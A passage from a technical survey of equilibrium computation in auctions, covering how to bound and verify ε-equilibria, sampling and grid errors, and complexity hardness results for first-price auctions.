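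The ex ante loss is smaller but still substantial. With steps of 1/6, it averages 0.063 over all values, about 35% of the 0.180 that a bidder expects to earn.

### Lower and upper bounds

If a program computes payoffs correctly, the largest gain it finds from a deviation is a *lower bound* on ε. An *upper bound* is a number that no type's gain from deviating can exceed, and proving one requires an argument that covers all the types and actions the program did not try. Only an upper bound shows that the strategies form an ε-equilibrium.

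The equilibrium with steps of 1/6 shows how far a lower bound can fall below the true interim ε, which is 0.167 here. A program that tries only bids in multiples of 1/6 finds no gain from deviating. One that tries every bid, but only at values of 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, finds a gain of 0.104. It finds the full 0.167 only if it also checks value 1.

Checking more types makes the estimate of the average loss more accurate, but can still miss the maximum loss if it falls between the types checked. In the investment game, switching at a signal of 0.1 has an interim ε of 0.4, but only players with signals between 0.1 and 0.13 lose anything. A program that checks thirty evenly spaced signals, including 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25, misses that range and reports a loss of zero.

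A finer grid usually helps, but not always. *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* describes a game in which a leader picks a number and a follower responds with 1 if the number is exactly $\sqrt2$ and −1 otherwise. The leader's payoff is the follower's response. A grid with steps of $1/2^D$ never contains $\sqrt2$, however large $D$ is, so the leader's best computed payoff is always −1. The paper's guarantee therefore covers only rivals whose actions change gradually with what they observe. It also requires continuous payoffs, which auctions don't have, and it holds only in the limit as the number of simulations grows and the grid becomes finer.

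Sampling noise can push the estimate in the opposite direction. In the uniform auction, a bidder with value 0.5 who bids 0.25 wins half the time and gains 0.25 on each win, so an estimate of the expected payoff from 1,000 random draws has a standard error of about 0.004. Suppose a program compares 100 equally good bids, and the errors in its estimates are independent. The program will overestimate the payoff of the bid that looks best by about 0.010 on average, because it picks that bid partly for its lucky draws.

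The multi-stage study found both errors in a sale of two items, one after the other, to three bidders. The rivals played their equilibrium strategies, so the true loss was zero. With few simulations, the estimated loss was far too high. With many, it became negative, because the best strategy on the grid earned less than the continuous strategy being tested.

A program can avoid the upward error by choosing the best deviation on one sample and measuring its gain on a fresh one. The second estimate is correct on average for that deviation, so apart from sampling error it is a lower bound on the gain from the best possible deviation.

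### Why checking the ends of each cell is enough

Bosshard and colleagues prove an upper bound for auctions that meet three conditions:

- A bidder's payoff is the value of what they win minus what they pay.
- Values are bounded.
- The bidders' values are independent of each other.

The auction can otherwise use any rule for choosing winners and setting payments. The theorem applies to strategies that are constant within cells of the type space, so the program first rounds its strategies by having every type in a cell bid what the original strategy prescribes at the cell's lower end.

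Here is the proof for bidders who want only one item or bundle. Fix a bid $b$, and let $P(b)$ be the probability that it wins and $C(b)$ the expected payment. A bidder with value $v$ then expects

$$v\,P(b)-C(b).$$

Because values are independent, $P(b)$ and $C(b)$ do not depend on $v$, so this is a straight line in $v$. Let $R(v)$ be the best expected payoff that value $v$ can get from any bid, which is the upper edge of all these lines. This edge is convex. To see why, take a value $v=\lambda x+(1-\lambda)y$ between $x$ and $y$. The height of any line at $v$ is the same weighted average of its heights at $x$ and $y$, and these are at most $R(x)$ and $R(y)$. So

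$$R(v)\le \lambda R(x)+(1-\lambda)R(y).$$

Now let $x$ and $y$ be the ends of a cell in which every type bids $b$. The loss at $v$ is $R(v)$ minus the line for $b$. Subtracting a straight line from a convex function leaves it convex, and a convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends. No type in the cell therefore loses more than the larger of

$$R(x)-\big(xP(b)-C(b)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad R(y)-\big(yP(b)-C(b)\big).$$

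The largest of these numbers over all cells and all bidders is an upper bound on the interim ε.

A rival using the strategy with steps of 1/6 bids 0 with probability 1/4, 1/6 with probability 1/4 and 1/3 with probability 1/2. The best options are to bid slightly above one of these bids, which wins with probability 1/4, 1/2 or 1 respectively. The best payoffs at values of 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 1 are therefore 0, 1/16, 1/6 and 2/3.

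| Values in the cell | Bid | Chance of winning | Loss at the lower end | Loss at the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/32 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 1/6 | 3/8 | 1/32 | 1/24 |
| 1/2 to 1 | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/24 | 1/6 |

The bound is 1/6, which is exactly what a bidder with value 1 can gain by deviating. Four best-response calculations therefore bound the loss for every value between 0 and 1. In the middle cell, the loss falls to 1/48 at a value of 1/3 and then rises, consistent with its convexity.

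The bound is also exact in general for step strategies, as long as the best-response payoffs are exact. Types just below the upper end of a cell use the cell's bid, so their losses come arbitrarily close to the loss computed at that end.

Rounding a good strategy to steps can make it worse, however. Suppose both bidders round the equilibrium $v/2$ down to $K$ equal steps. The top step is a bid of $\frac{K-1}{2K}$, which the rival makes with probability $1/K$. A bidder with value 1 who bids slightly more wins all of these ties instead of half, and gains

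$$\frac1{2K}\Big(1-\frac{K-1}{2K}\Big)=\frac{K+1}{4K^2}.$$

By the theorem, this is the interim ε. It is 0.0025 with 100 steps, and reducing it to 0.00001 takes about 25,000 steps, even though the program started from the exact equilibrium.

If bidders have values for several bundles, the cells are boxes and the program checks every corner. Neighbouring boxes share corners, and a fixed bid's payoff at one corner determines its payoff at the others, so the program needs only one best-response search per grid point. The number of grid points still grows quickly with the number of bundles, as it does in the search for the equilibrium. In the most precise VCG-nearest run on the eight-item auction, verification took about three quarters of the computing time.

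The first condition rules out risk-averse bidders, because their payoff from winning, such as $\sqrt{v-b}$, is not linear in $v$. The third rules out dependent values, because a bidder's own value then affects $P(b)$. Bosshard and colleagues note that no bound can cover dependent values without some assumption about the auction's rules, since a small change in one bidder's value could accompany a large change in the rivals' bids.

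### How the bound performed

Bosshard and colleagues compared their upper bound with a simple lower bound, the largest loss at any grid point, on the eight local-local-global auctions in which bidders' values are independent. As they added points, the lower bound hardly changed and the upper bound fell steadily. The two were very close with 512 points and agreed to the precision of the computer's arithmetic with 8,192. The steps were less of a problem in these auctions than in the two-bidder example, because the local bidders compete against a global bidder whose bids are spread smoothly, so rounding the local bidders' strategies creates no ties.

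In the other eight auctions, the local bidders' values are correlated and the theorem does not apply, so the program uses only the lower bound, computed in these tests on 1,000 evenly spaced values. This estimate is probably accurate in the correlated auctions too, because the two bounds agreed wherever Bosshard and colleagues could compare them. That reasoning assumes that the loss changes gradually with the type, as it did in every auction they studied, and it would fail in the investment game.

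They also tested how much the random draws affect the result. For each auction, they ran the search with 50 different sets of random numbers while keeping the verification set fixed, and then did the reverse. The standard deviation of ε never exceeded 0.0000006, against a target ε of 0.00001.

The largest distance from a known equilibrium, 0.0039, occurred under the *proxy* payment rule with the prior $v^2$. The published formula that turned out to be wrong came from Ausubel and Baranov and concerned the *nearest-bid* rule with the same prior. For independent values, the corrected strategy is

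$$\beta(v)=\frac{1}{\sqrt8}\,\ln\frac{\sqrt2+v}{\sqrt2-v},$$

so a local bidder with value 1 bids 0.623. A method that reports only a small ε could not have exposed the mistake, since the comparison required a distance between strategies.

### Errors that the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes the best-response payoffs at the cell ends are known, but the program has to estimate them. Pieroth and Sandholm object that the guarantee therefore does not account for two errors, one from averaging over random draws and one from searching for the best bid.

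The search error can be large. Suppose, as in the discussion of gradient search, that the rival is equally likely to bid up to 0.1 or between 0.4 and 0.5. A bidder with value 1 who bids 0.1 would earn 0.05 more by bidding 0.5. But a pattern search that starts at 0.1 with a spacing of 0.1 first tries 0 and 0.2, which both earn less. It then halves the spacing, finds nothing better and reports a loss of zero. Repeating the test with new random numbers would not reveal this error, because the search misses the bid of 0.5 every time.

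Bosshard and colleagues acknowledge that their ε depends on the settings of the verification step, and they ask users to report those settings. For the small auctions, they verified with 20,000 draws instead of the search's 10,000, and allowed the pattern search 20 steps instead of 12. Results varied little across runs, so sampling error is unlikely to matter there. They did not run the same test on the eight-item auction because it would have taken too much computation.

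Pieroth and Sandholm derive a bound that includes both errors. Their method needs only samples of the bidders' types and bids, not a formula for the prior. For independent values it works as follows:

1. Draw $N$ independent samples of the rivals' bids.
2. Lay a grid of width $w$ over the bidder's own values and bids.
3. For every value on the grid, compute the average gain over the samples from switching to each bid on the grid, and record the largest gain.
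4. Add a margin for sampling error and a margin for whatever lies between the grid points.

The result is an upper bound on the interim ε that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

The sampling margin has to cover all values and bids at once, since the program picks the largest gain after seeing the data. It depends on the *pseudo-dimension*, which measures how many different patterns the payoffs can produce on a set of samples. The margin shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of samples.

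The grid margin is harder to control because payoffs jump. In a first-price auction, each sampled rival bid produces a payoff that jumps where the bidder's own bid passes it. The samples are *dispersed* if no interval of radius $w$ contains more than $k$ of these jumps. Moving from the best bid to the nearest grid point then changes the outcome in at most $k$ of the $N$ samples. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and away from the jumps they change at most as fast as the bid, the average payoff changes by at most

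$$\frac{N-k}{N}\,w+\frac{2k}{N}.$$

If the rival bids half their value, their bids are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and an interval of radius 0.005 contains about 2% of them. The margin is then roughly 0.045, and a finer grid reduces it.

If the rival uses the strategy with steps of 1/6, half of the sampled bids are exactly 1/3, so every interval around 1/3, however narrow, contains half of the jumps and the margin is useless. Pieroth and Sandholm therefore require strategies that are smooth and neither too steep nor too flat. This excludes strategies with the same bid over a range of values, which can result from a reserve price or a budget limit. It also excludes the step strategies that Bosshard and colleagues require, so the two guarantees cover different strategies.

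The margins are also large. For a first-price auction with two bidders and a 95% guarantee, the part of their formula that covers jumps is about 0.15 with a million samples, however fine the grid. That is almost as much as a bidder expects to earn in the uniform auction, which is 0.167. With 100 million samples, the part that covers jumps falls to 0.016.

In this simple auction, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality gives a much better result. The only unknown is each bid's chance of winning, and a million samples of the rival's bid estimate it to within 0.00136 at every bid, with 95% probability. The margin for comparing two bids is therefore 0.0027. The general formula is useful where no such shortcut exists, as in auctions of several identical units.

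### Samples when types depend on each other

When types are dependent and continuous, each sampled type has its own beliefs, meaning its own conditional distribution of the rivals' types, and the sample contains only one draw from each distribution. Pieroth and Sandholm group the samples into cells by the bidder's own type and treat all types in a cell as if they held the same beliefs. This adds an error $\tau$, the largest difference between the probabilities that two types in the same cell can assign to the same event.

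The guarantee is ex ante, so each cell's error counts in proportion to the cell's share of the samples. The formula also caps each error at 1, so a few cells in which beliefs change quickly have a limited effect on the bound.

Narrower cells reduce $\tau$ but leave fewer samples in each. In the investment game, two players whose signals differ by $w$ can disagree by up to $w/0.06$ about the probability of an event. Reducing $\tau$ to 0.01 therefore requires cells 0.0006 wide, or about 5,000 cells, and each needs enough samples.

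An earlier paper by Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019) used samples to test truthful bidding. It included an ex ante guarantee for dependent types, which they withdrew after Pieroth and Sandholm pointed out that it ignored strategies in which the bid depends on the type. For example, suppose both bidders in the uniform auction bid their full value, and one looks for a better strategy. The best bid that stays the same for every value is 0.25, which earns 0.0625 on average. Bidding half one's value earns 0.083, so a test restricted to constant bids would understate the loss from bidding full value by a quarter.

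In combinatorial auctions where bidders can bid on every bundle, the grid width in the guarantee shrinks in proportion to $L^{-2^{m+1}}$, where $m$ is the number of items and $L$ measures how flat the strategies are. For bidders who bid half their value, $L=2$. With eight items, the width then shrinks by a factor of $2^{512}$, or about $10^{154}$, so no computer could search such a grid. Pieroth and Sandholm suggest that auctions with more structure, such as those where items are substitutes, may allow better bounds. They have not yet applied their method to computed equilibria.

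For large auctions, the practical options are therefore to apply a rigorous theorem to estimated numbers, or to search thoroughly for deviations and take the largest gain found as a lower bound on what a bidder could gain by deviating. Some researchers train a learning program to exploit the strategies. This can find deviations that a simple search misses, but the result is still a lower bound.

### Small loss, wrong strategy

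Even an exact ε measures payoffs and not the distance between strategies. In the uniform auction with two bidders, a bidder with value $v$ who misses the best bid $v/2$ by $d$ expects

$$2\Big(\frac v2+d\Big)\Big(\frac v2-d\Big)=\frac{v^2}{2}-2d^2,$$

so the error costs $2d^2$. An ε of 0.001 therefore allows an error of about 0.022 in the bid. To bring the error down to about 0.002, a program has to make ε a hundred times smaller, or 0.00001.

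With more bidders, the same ε can permit much larger errors. Suppose ten bidders have uniform values, so that the equilibrium is to bid 90% of one's value, but everyone with a value below 0.3 bids zero instead. A bidder with a value just below 0.3 could gain by bidding slightly more than zero, but only when all nine rivals also have values below 0.3, which happens about twice in 100,000 auctions. The expected gain is below 0.000006, and no other type can gain more. These strategies therefore pass a test with an interim ε of 0.00001, although the equilibrium bid for a value just below 0.3 is about 0.27.

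The tests that Bichler and colleagues ran for SODA contain a case of this kind, the second-price auction with three bidders and a common value, in which equilibrium bids range from 0 to 1:

| Method | Payoff lost | Distance from equilibrium bids |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | 0.0% | 0.439 |
| Frank-Wolfe | 0.0% | 0.196 |
| Projected gradient ascent | 0.3% | 0.018 |
| Neural pseudogradient ascent | 0.0% | 0.009 |

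Fictitious play would look better than projected gradient ascent if judged by payoff alone, although its bids are more than 20 times further from equilibrium. Bichler and colleagues explain that the Frank-Wolfe strategy is wrong mainly for bidders with low estimates. These bidders bid low, so the errors hardly affect the strategy's payoff.

The loss in this table is measured against rivals who play the known equilibrium, whereas ε is measured against rivals who play the computed strategy. The two can differ widely. Suppose that in a second-price auction with two bidders and uniform values, everyone bids their value, except that types above 0.99 bid 5. Against a truthful rival, a type just above 0.99 loses only about 0.00005 on average by bidding 5. If both bidders use the strategy, this type has a 1% chance of tying at 5, in which case it wins and pays 5 half the time, so it loses about 0.02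 on average. Researchers use the loss against equilibrium rivals because it is easy to compute when they know the equilibrium, but they need the loss against the computed strategy to determine whether the strategies are an ε-equilibrium.

Conversely, a strategy close to equilibrium has a small loss under suitable conditions. *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (2025) proves this for symmetric first-price auctions. If $n$ bidders draw their values independently from a distribution whose density never exceeds $\phi$, and their common strategy is within $d$ of the exact equilibrium, then that strategy is an ε-equilibrium with ε at most $2n\phi d$. A similar result holds for affiliated values, with a constant that depends on the ratio between the highest and lowest density.

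For two bidders with uniform values, the bound is $4d$, whereas the loss calculated above grew with $d^2$. The difference comes from ties, which rounding can create. Rounding $v/2$ down to $K$ steps moves each bid by at most $1/(2K)$ and creates a loss of about $1/(4K)$, half the distance. So a general bound cannot shrink faster than in proportion to $d$.

The right measure depends on the purpose. Bidders who want to know whether a strategy is good enough need a small interim ε, while an analyst who infers bidders' values from their bids needs the computed strategies to be accurate. In a game with several equilibria, such as the bargaining game, even an ε of zero doesn't show which equilibrium the players would choose.

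When the equilibrium is unknown, nobody can directly measure how far an answer is from it. Running the program from different starting points and with finer settings shows how much the results differ. A wide spread is a clear warning, but a narrow one is weaker evidence of accuracy because all the runs may share the same error.

### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to recompute ε and judge what it rules out. The table lists the main details, with Bosshard and colleagues' more precise first-price run on the eight-item auction as an example.

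| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| The game, including the prior | Six bidders, eight items, independent uniform values up to 1 for local and 2 for global bidders |
| The exact strategies that ε refers to | Step functions on a grid of 100 by 100 values per bidder |
| Interim or ex ante ε, and its size compared with payoffs or values | Interim ε of 0.0019, or 0.19% of a local bidder's highest value |
| The deviations that ε covers | Any bids on the two bundles the bidder wants, and no bids on others |
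| Lower bound, upper bound or estimate | Upper bound for step strategies, using estimated best-response payoffs |
| How the program estimated payoffs, and the margin for sampling error | 200,000 draws per payoff, with no margin added |
| How the program searched for the best deviation | Pattern search with a first spacing of 0.1 and at most 12 steps |
| Number of runs, starting points and failures | One run, starting from truthful bids |
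| Distance from a known equilibrium, or from other runs | No known equilibrium; at most 0.0039 in the smaller auctions with known solutions |

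## What no algorithm can do in the worst case

A program can measure ε once it has an answer, but it may never find an answer with a small ε. None of the methods so far guarantees a small ε in reasonable time for every auction. For several kinds of auction, theorists have proved that no method can give this guarantee unless a large family of other problems that appear intractable is in fact easy.

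### What a hardness result means

Complexity theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the input, which here describes the bidders, the permitted bids and the prior. To show that finding equilibria is hard, they use a *reduction*, a recipe that turns any instance of another problem into an auction. If the other problem is to solve a set of equations, the recipe builds an auction from the equations, and every equilibrium of that auction reveals a solution. An efficient program for auctions would then solve the equations efficiently too. A problem is *hard* for a class if such a recipe exists for everything in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Four classes matter here:

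- NP contains yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes", such as whether some choice of true and false satisfies a logical formula.
- PPAD contains search problems that always have a solution, because a certain path must lead to one, though the path may be astronomically long. Finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary finite game is PPAD-complete.
- FIXP contains problems that amount to finding an exact fixed point of a function built from arithmetic operations, meaning a point that the function leaves unchanged.
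- PP contains yes-or-no questions about whether most of an enormous number of cases meet a condition. It includes all of NP.

The complexity classes PPAD and FIXP suit auctions in which a theorem guarantees an equilibrium and the only task is to find it. If an equilibrium may not exist, NP is the relevant class for deciding whether there is one.

Hardness results assume that some problems in the complexity class have no efficient algorithm. They also concern the worst case, so they only rule out a program that is fast on every auction. A program could still be fast on the auctions people want to solve.

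### Equilibria that no fraction can express

Even a tiny auction can have an equilibrium that a computer cannot store exactly. Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions*, give an example with three bidders, values uniform on $[0,1]$ and two permitted bids, 0 and 1/2. Suppose bidders switch from 0 to 1/2 at a value of $s$. By the earlier formula for finitely many bids, a bid of 0 wins with probability $s^2/3$ and a bid of 1/2 with probability $(1+s+s^2)/3$. A bidder with value $s$ must be indifferent, so

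$$s\cdot\frac{s^2}{3}=\Big(s-\frac12\Big)\frac{1+s+s^2}{3}.$$

This simplifies to $s^2+s=1$, so $s=(\sqrt5-1)/2\approx0.618$, which is irrational.

The equilibrium in this example is also the fixed point of a map. The map moves a jump point $s$ up by the amount that a bidder with value $s$ would gain by bidding 0 instead of 1/2, or down by the amount that bidder would lose. This sends $s$ to $s+(1-s-s^2)/6$. A jump at 0.5 moves to 0.542, a jump at 1 moves to 0.833, and only a jump at 0.618 does not move. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues construct a similar map for any number of bidders and bids. Their map is continuous, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point. Finding an approximate fixed point is a PPAD problem, and finding an exact one is a FIXP problem.

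In this auction, rounding the jump to 0.618 gives an interim ε of about 0.00001. A small ε does not guarantee that strategies are near an exact equilibrium. Finding strategies that are guaranteed to be near one is a harder problem, and the FIXP results apply to that problem.

### Hardness results for auctions

In *Simultaneous Bayesian Auctions and Computational Complexity* (2014), Cai and Papadimitriou studied selling several items at once, each in its own auction. They proved that computing a Bayes-Nash equilibrium in this setting is PP-hard, and that even finding an approximate one is NP-hard for some small ε. A bidder's value here can depend on the whole combination of items won, so the result does not settle the single-item case.

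Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues studied that case in 2021, with continuous values and a finite list of bids. Their priors are *subjective*, meaning two bidders can hold different beliefs about a third bidder's value. They proved that finding an ε-equilibrium is PPAD-complete for some constant ε and finding an exact equilibrium is FIXP-complete.

The proof starts from a *generalized circuit*, a set of numbers between 0 and 1, each of which must equal a simple function of one or two others. For example, the conditions $x=1-y$ and $y=\min(1,2x)$ have the solution $x=1/3$, $y=2/3$. When thousands of numbers depend on each other in loops, they can't be calculated one after another, and finding even an approximate solution is PPAD-hard.

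The reduction creates one bidder for each number, plus up to nine helpers. The value at which a number's bidder switches from bidding 1/5 to bidding 2/5 encodes that number. To make the switch depend only on the right inputs, the bidder's prior puts the values of all but one or two rivals below 1/5. Bidders never bid more than their value, so the bidder expects those rivals to bid zero and responds only to the remaining one or two. Other bidders can have different priors over the same rivals, which lets the proof connect the numbers in any pattern.

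This approach fails if all bidders share one prior and their values are independent, because every bidder then faces almost the same rivals. Chen and Peng (2023), in *Complexity of Equilibria in First-Price Auctions under General Tie-Breaking Rules*, use the tie-breaking rule instead. The auctioneer sets the winning chances separately for every pair and every trio of bidders who might tie, and settles larger ties by a fair draw. In the proof, every bidder's value is near zero with high probability, so usually at most a few rivals matter and a bidder's chance of winning is almost linear in the rivals' strategies. The individual tie chances then determine how strongly each bidder affects each of the others. Finding an ε-equilibrium under this rule is PPAD-complete, even with three permitted bids, if ε shrinks polynomially as the number of bidders grows.

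Later results went back to breaking ties by a fair draw but assumed discrete values. A *pure* equilibrium, in which no bidder randomises, may then not exist. *On the Computation of Equilibria in Discrete First-Price Auctions* proves that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete when priors are subjective. It also proves that finding a *mixed* equilibrium, in which bidders may randomise, is PPAD-complete.

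*Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* shows that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-hard even when all bidders share one prior instead of holding subjective beliefs. The prior can correlate their values in any way. Each combination of values in the prior gives only a few bidders a positive value, so a logical formula can again be translated into small groups of bidders. A bidder who represents the result of one step of the formula also takes part in the next step, which could distort that bidder's incentives. The proof therefore makes each later use of a bidder far less likely than the earlier one, so that it hardly affects the best bid. Finally, the proof attaches an auction without a pure equilibrium, so that the whole auction has one only if the formula can be satisfied.

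Circuits contain loops, so this ordering does not work for them. *On the Complexity of Mixed Equilibria in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents each number by two bidders, one for the result of a calculation and one for its use as an input to other calculations. Frequent small auctions force the second bidder to copy the first without affecting the first bidder's incentives. The paper uses this construction to prove that finding a mixed equilibrium is PPAD-complete for a constant ε.

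The table lists the hardness results for first-price auctions of one item with finitely many bids.

| Source | Values | Prior | Ties | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021 | Continuous | Independent, subjective | Fair draw | Find an ε-equilibrium, ε constant | PPAD-complete |
| Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021 | Continuous | Independent, subjective | Fair draw | Find an exact equilibrium | FIXP-complete |
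| Chen and Peng | Continuous | Independent, common | Auctioneer sets chances for ties of two or three | Find an ε-equilibrium, ε shrinking | PPAD-complete |
| *On the Computation of Equilibria in Discrete First-Price Auctions* | Discrete | Independent, subjective | Fair draw | Decide whether a pure equilibrium exists | NP-complete |
| *On the Computation of Equilibria in Discrete First-Price Auctions* | Discrete | Independent, subjective | Fair draw | Find a mixed equilibrium | PPAD-complete |
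| *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* | Discrete | Correlated, common | Fair draw | Decide whether a pure equilibrium exists | NP-hard |
| Chen and colleagues | Discrete | Correlated, common | Fair draw | Find a mixed equilibrium, ε constant | PPAD-complete |

Results for discrete values also matter for continuous ones. Each discrete value can be replaced by a narrow range of values. Sorting the random bids within each range, as in the earlier example with two cells, then turns a mixed equilibrium of the discrete auction into a pure equilibrium of the continuous one.

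Second-price auctions are easy to solve when bidders can simply bid their values, but budgets can make them hard. Shimizu (2026), in *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions*, proves that computing an exact equilibrium is FIXP-complete in three models of automated advertising auctions, where a financial limit links a bidder's spending across items. This is true even though no bidder in these models has private information.

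### What efficient algorithms can do

A *polynomial-time approximation scheme* accepts any target ε and runs in polynomial time for any fixed ε, but its running time may grow exponentially as ε shrinks. In a *fully* polynomial scheme, the running time is also polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$.

The schemes for first-price auctions first discard most of the permitted bids, leaving neighbouring ones about ε apart. An equilibrium with the remaining bids is an ε-equilibrium with the full set, because a bidder gains at most ε by switching to a discarded bid. The next higher remaining bid wins at least as often and costs at most ε more. If that bid exceeds the bidder's value, the discarded bid would earn less than ε.

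About $1/\varepsilon$ bids remain. If there are few bidders, or the bidders are all alike, a program can write the equilibrium conditions as polynomial inequalities and solve them with a general algebraic method, in time exponential in the number of unknowns. This works for both independent and affiliated values. However, *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* notes that running it requires implementing a highly technical algorithm, so these schemes are mainly of theoretical interest.

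Chen and Peng's scheme allows any number of bidders with different priors, provided values are independent and a fair draw settles ties. For $n$ bidders, it finds an ex ante ε-equilibrium in time proportional to $n^4$ times a factor that depends only on ε. Chen and Peng also give an efficient way to turn an ex ante ε-equilibrium into an interim one, but ε then rises to $(2n+10)\sqrt\varepsilon$. With ten bidders, an interim ε of 0.01 requires an ex ante ε of about 0.0000001. Because the required ex ante ε shrinks as $n$ grows, the two steps together no longer have a polynomial bound.

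Equilibria are much easier to compute when the priors are independent and identical. With finitely many bids, the 2026 algorithm that searches for the top type's payoff is efficient even for a tiny ε. If any bid is allowed and the distribution function is piecewise polynomial, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues compute the exact equilibrium in polynomial time. The standard formula then gives the bid as a ratio of two polynomials on each piece, so a bidder whose value is a rational number also bids a rational number.

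Correlated equilibria are easier to find. *On the Computation of Equilibria in Discrete First-Price Auctions* gives a polynomial-time algorithm that computes them exactly, even with subjective priors, but they need not be Bayes-Nash equilibria.

### How many questions about the prior a program must ask

A program may have no formula for the prior and only be able to ask for the value of the distribution function $F$ at chosen points. If any bid is allowed and all bidders share the same prior, the program can use the symmetric formula from the first section, rewritten as

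$$\beta(v)=\int_0^v\left(1-\frac{F(t)^{n-1}}{F(v)^{n-1}}\right)dt.$$

The expression in brackets falls from 1 to 0 as $t$ rises. If a program queries $F$ at multiples of ε and uses the value at the start of each step, its errors add up to at most ε. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2026) prove that the resulting strategy is an interim ε-equilibrium. Computing the strategy takes about $1/\varepsilon$ queries, plus one for each value at which the bid is needed.

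They also prove that no program can do fundamentally better. The proof uses two distributions that return the same values for every query the program makes. Suppose there are two bidders, and every query so far has returned $F(x)=x$, but the program has not queried any value between 0.7 and 0.8. The prior could be uniform, or it could be uniform everywhere except in this gap, with nearly all the gap's probability squeezed between 0.799 and 0.8. The program has to return the same strategy in both cases.

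If the algorithm returns the uniform equilibrium $v/2$, a bidder with value 0.799 bids about 0.40. Under the squeezed prior, that bid beats the 70% of rivals with values below 0.7, but a bid just above 0.35 would beat the same rivals. The bidder therefore gives up about $0.7\times0.05=0.035$ in expected payoff.

If the strategy instead stays almost flat at 0.35 between 0.7 and 0.799, it fails under the uniform prior, because a bidder with value 0.7 could bid slightly more, beat another 10% of rivals and gain about $0.1\times0.35=0.035$. If the bid at value 0.7 is 0.35, the best compromise is for bids to rise by about 0.023 across the gap, which still leaves ε at about 0.016 under both priors.

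This loss is roughly proportional to the width of the gap. Any $k$ queries leave a gap of at least $\frac{1}{3(k+1)}$ somewhere between 2/3 and 1, so $k$ must grow in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. The theorem gives a minimum of $\frac{1}{45\varepsilon}-\frac65$ queries. For an ε of 0.0001, every program needs at least 222 queries, and the algorithm above uses about 10,000. The bound also holds for programs that choose each query based on earlier answers. Unlike the hardness results, it does not depend on any assumption about complexity classes.

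When bids come from a finite list, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$, because the program uses $F$ only around the jump points and can locate each one by repeated halving. The formula for continuous bids depends on $F$ at every lower value.

### The open case, and why programs still succeed

The main unsettled case is the textbook one in which bidders draw independent values from different, commonly known priors and ties are broken uniformly at random. Chen and Peng's scheme handles any fixed ex ante ε, but nobody has found an efficient algorithm for an ε that shrinks as the auction grows, or proved that none exists. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues still called the complexity of this case "wide open". Existing hardness proofs use subjective beliefs, special tie rules or correlation to make each bidder respond to a few chosen rivals, and this case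 has none of those features.

Numerical methods can do well in experiments despite the hardness theorems because the hard auctions are very different from the test cases. In a hardness proof, a circuit of 100 numbers can become an auction with 1,000 bidders, who hold almost a million beliefs about one another. Most tests of gradient methods and iterated best response had ten bidders or fewer, and many had identical bidders, for whom an efficient algorithm exists. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues also showed in 2021 that a polynomial-time algorithm exists even for subjective priors if the numbers of bidders and bids are fixed and the priors are piecewise polynomial. Their hardness proof requires an interim ε of 0.00001 or less, while many experiments accepted losses of 0.1% to 1% of the payoff.

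The theorems limit what anyone can hope to prove about these programs. The convergence theorem for gradient learning covers identical bidders. A similar theorem that guaranteed polynomial running time for all subjective or correlated priors would imply that every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. So a search that stalls on a large auction with such priors may have no bug, and the auction may have an equilibrium that is too hard to find.

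Checking a proposed answer remains easy in the independent case with finitely many bids, even with subjective priors. The main obstacle is ties, since 30 rivals can tie in over a billion combinations. A program can add the rivals one at a time and store only the probability, for each possible number of ties, that this many have tied so far and none has bid more. This takes about 500 numbers instead of a billion. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues use this method to test in polynomial time whether given strategies form an interim ε-equilibrium.
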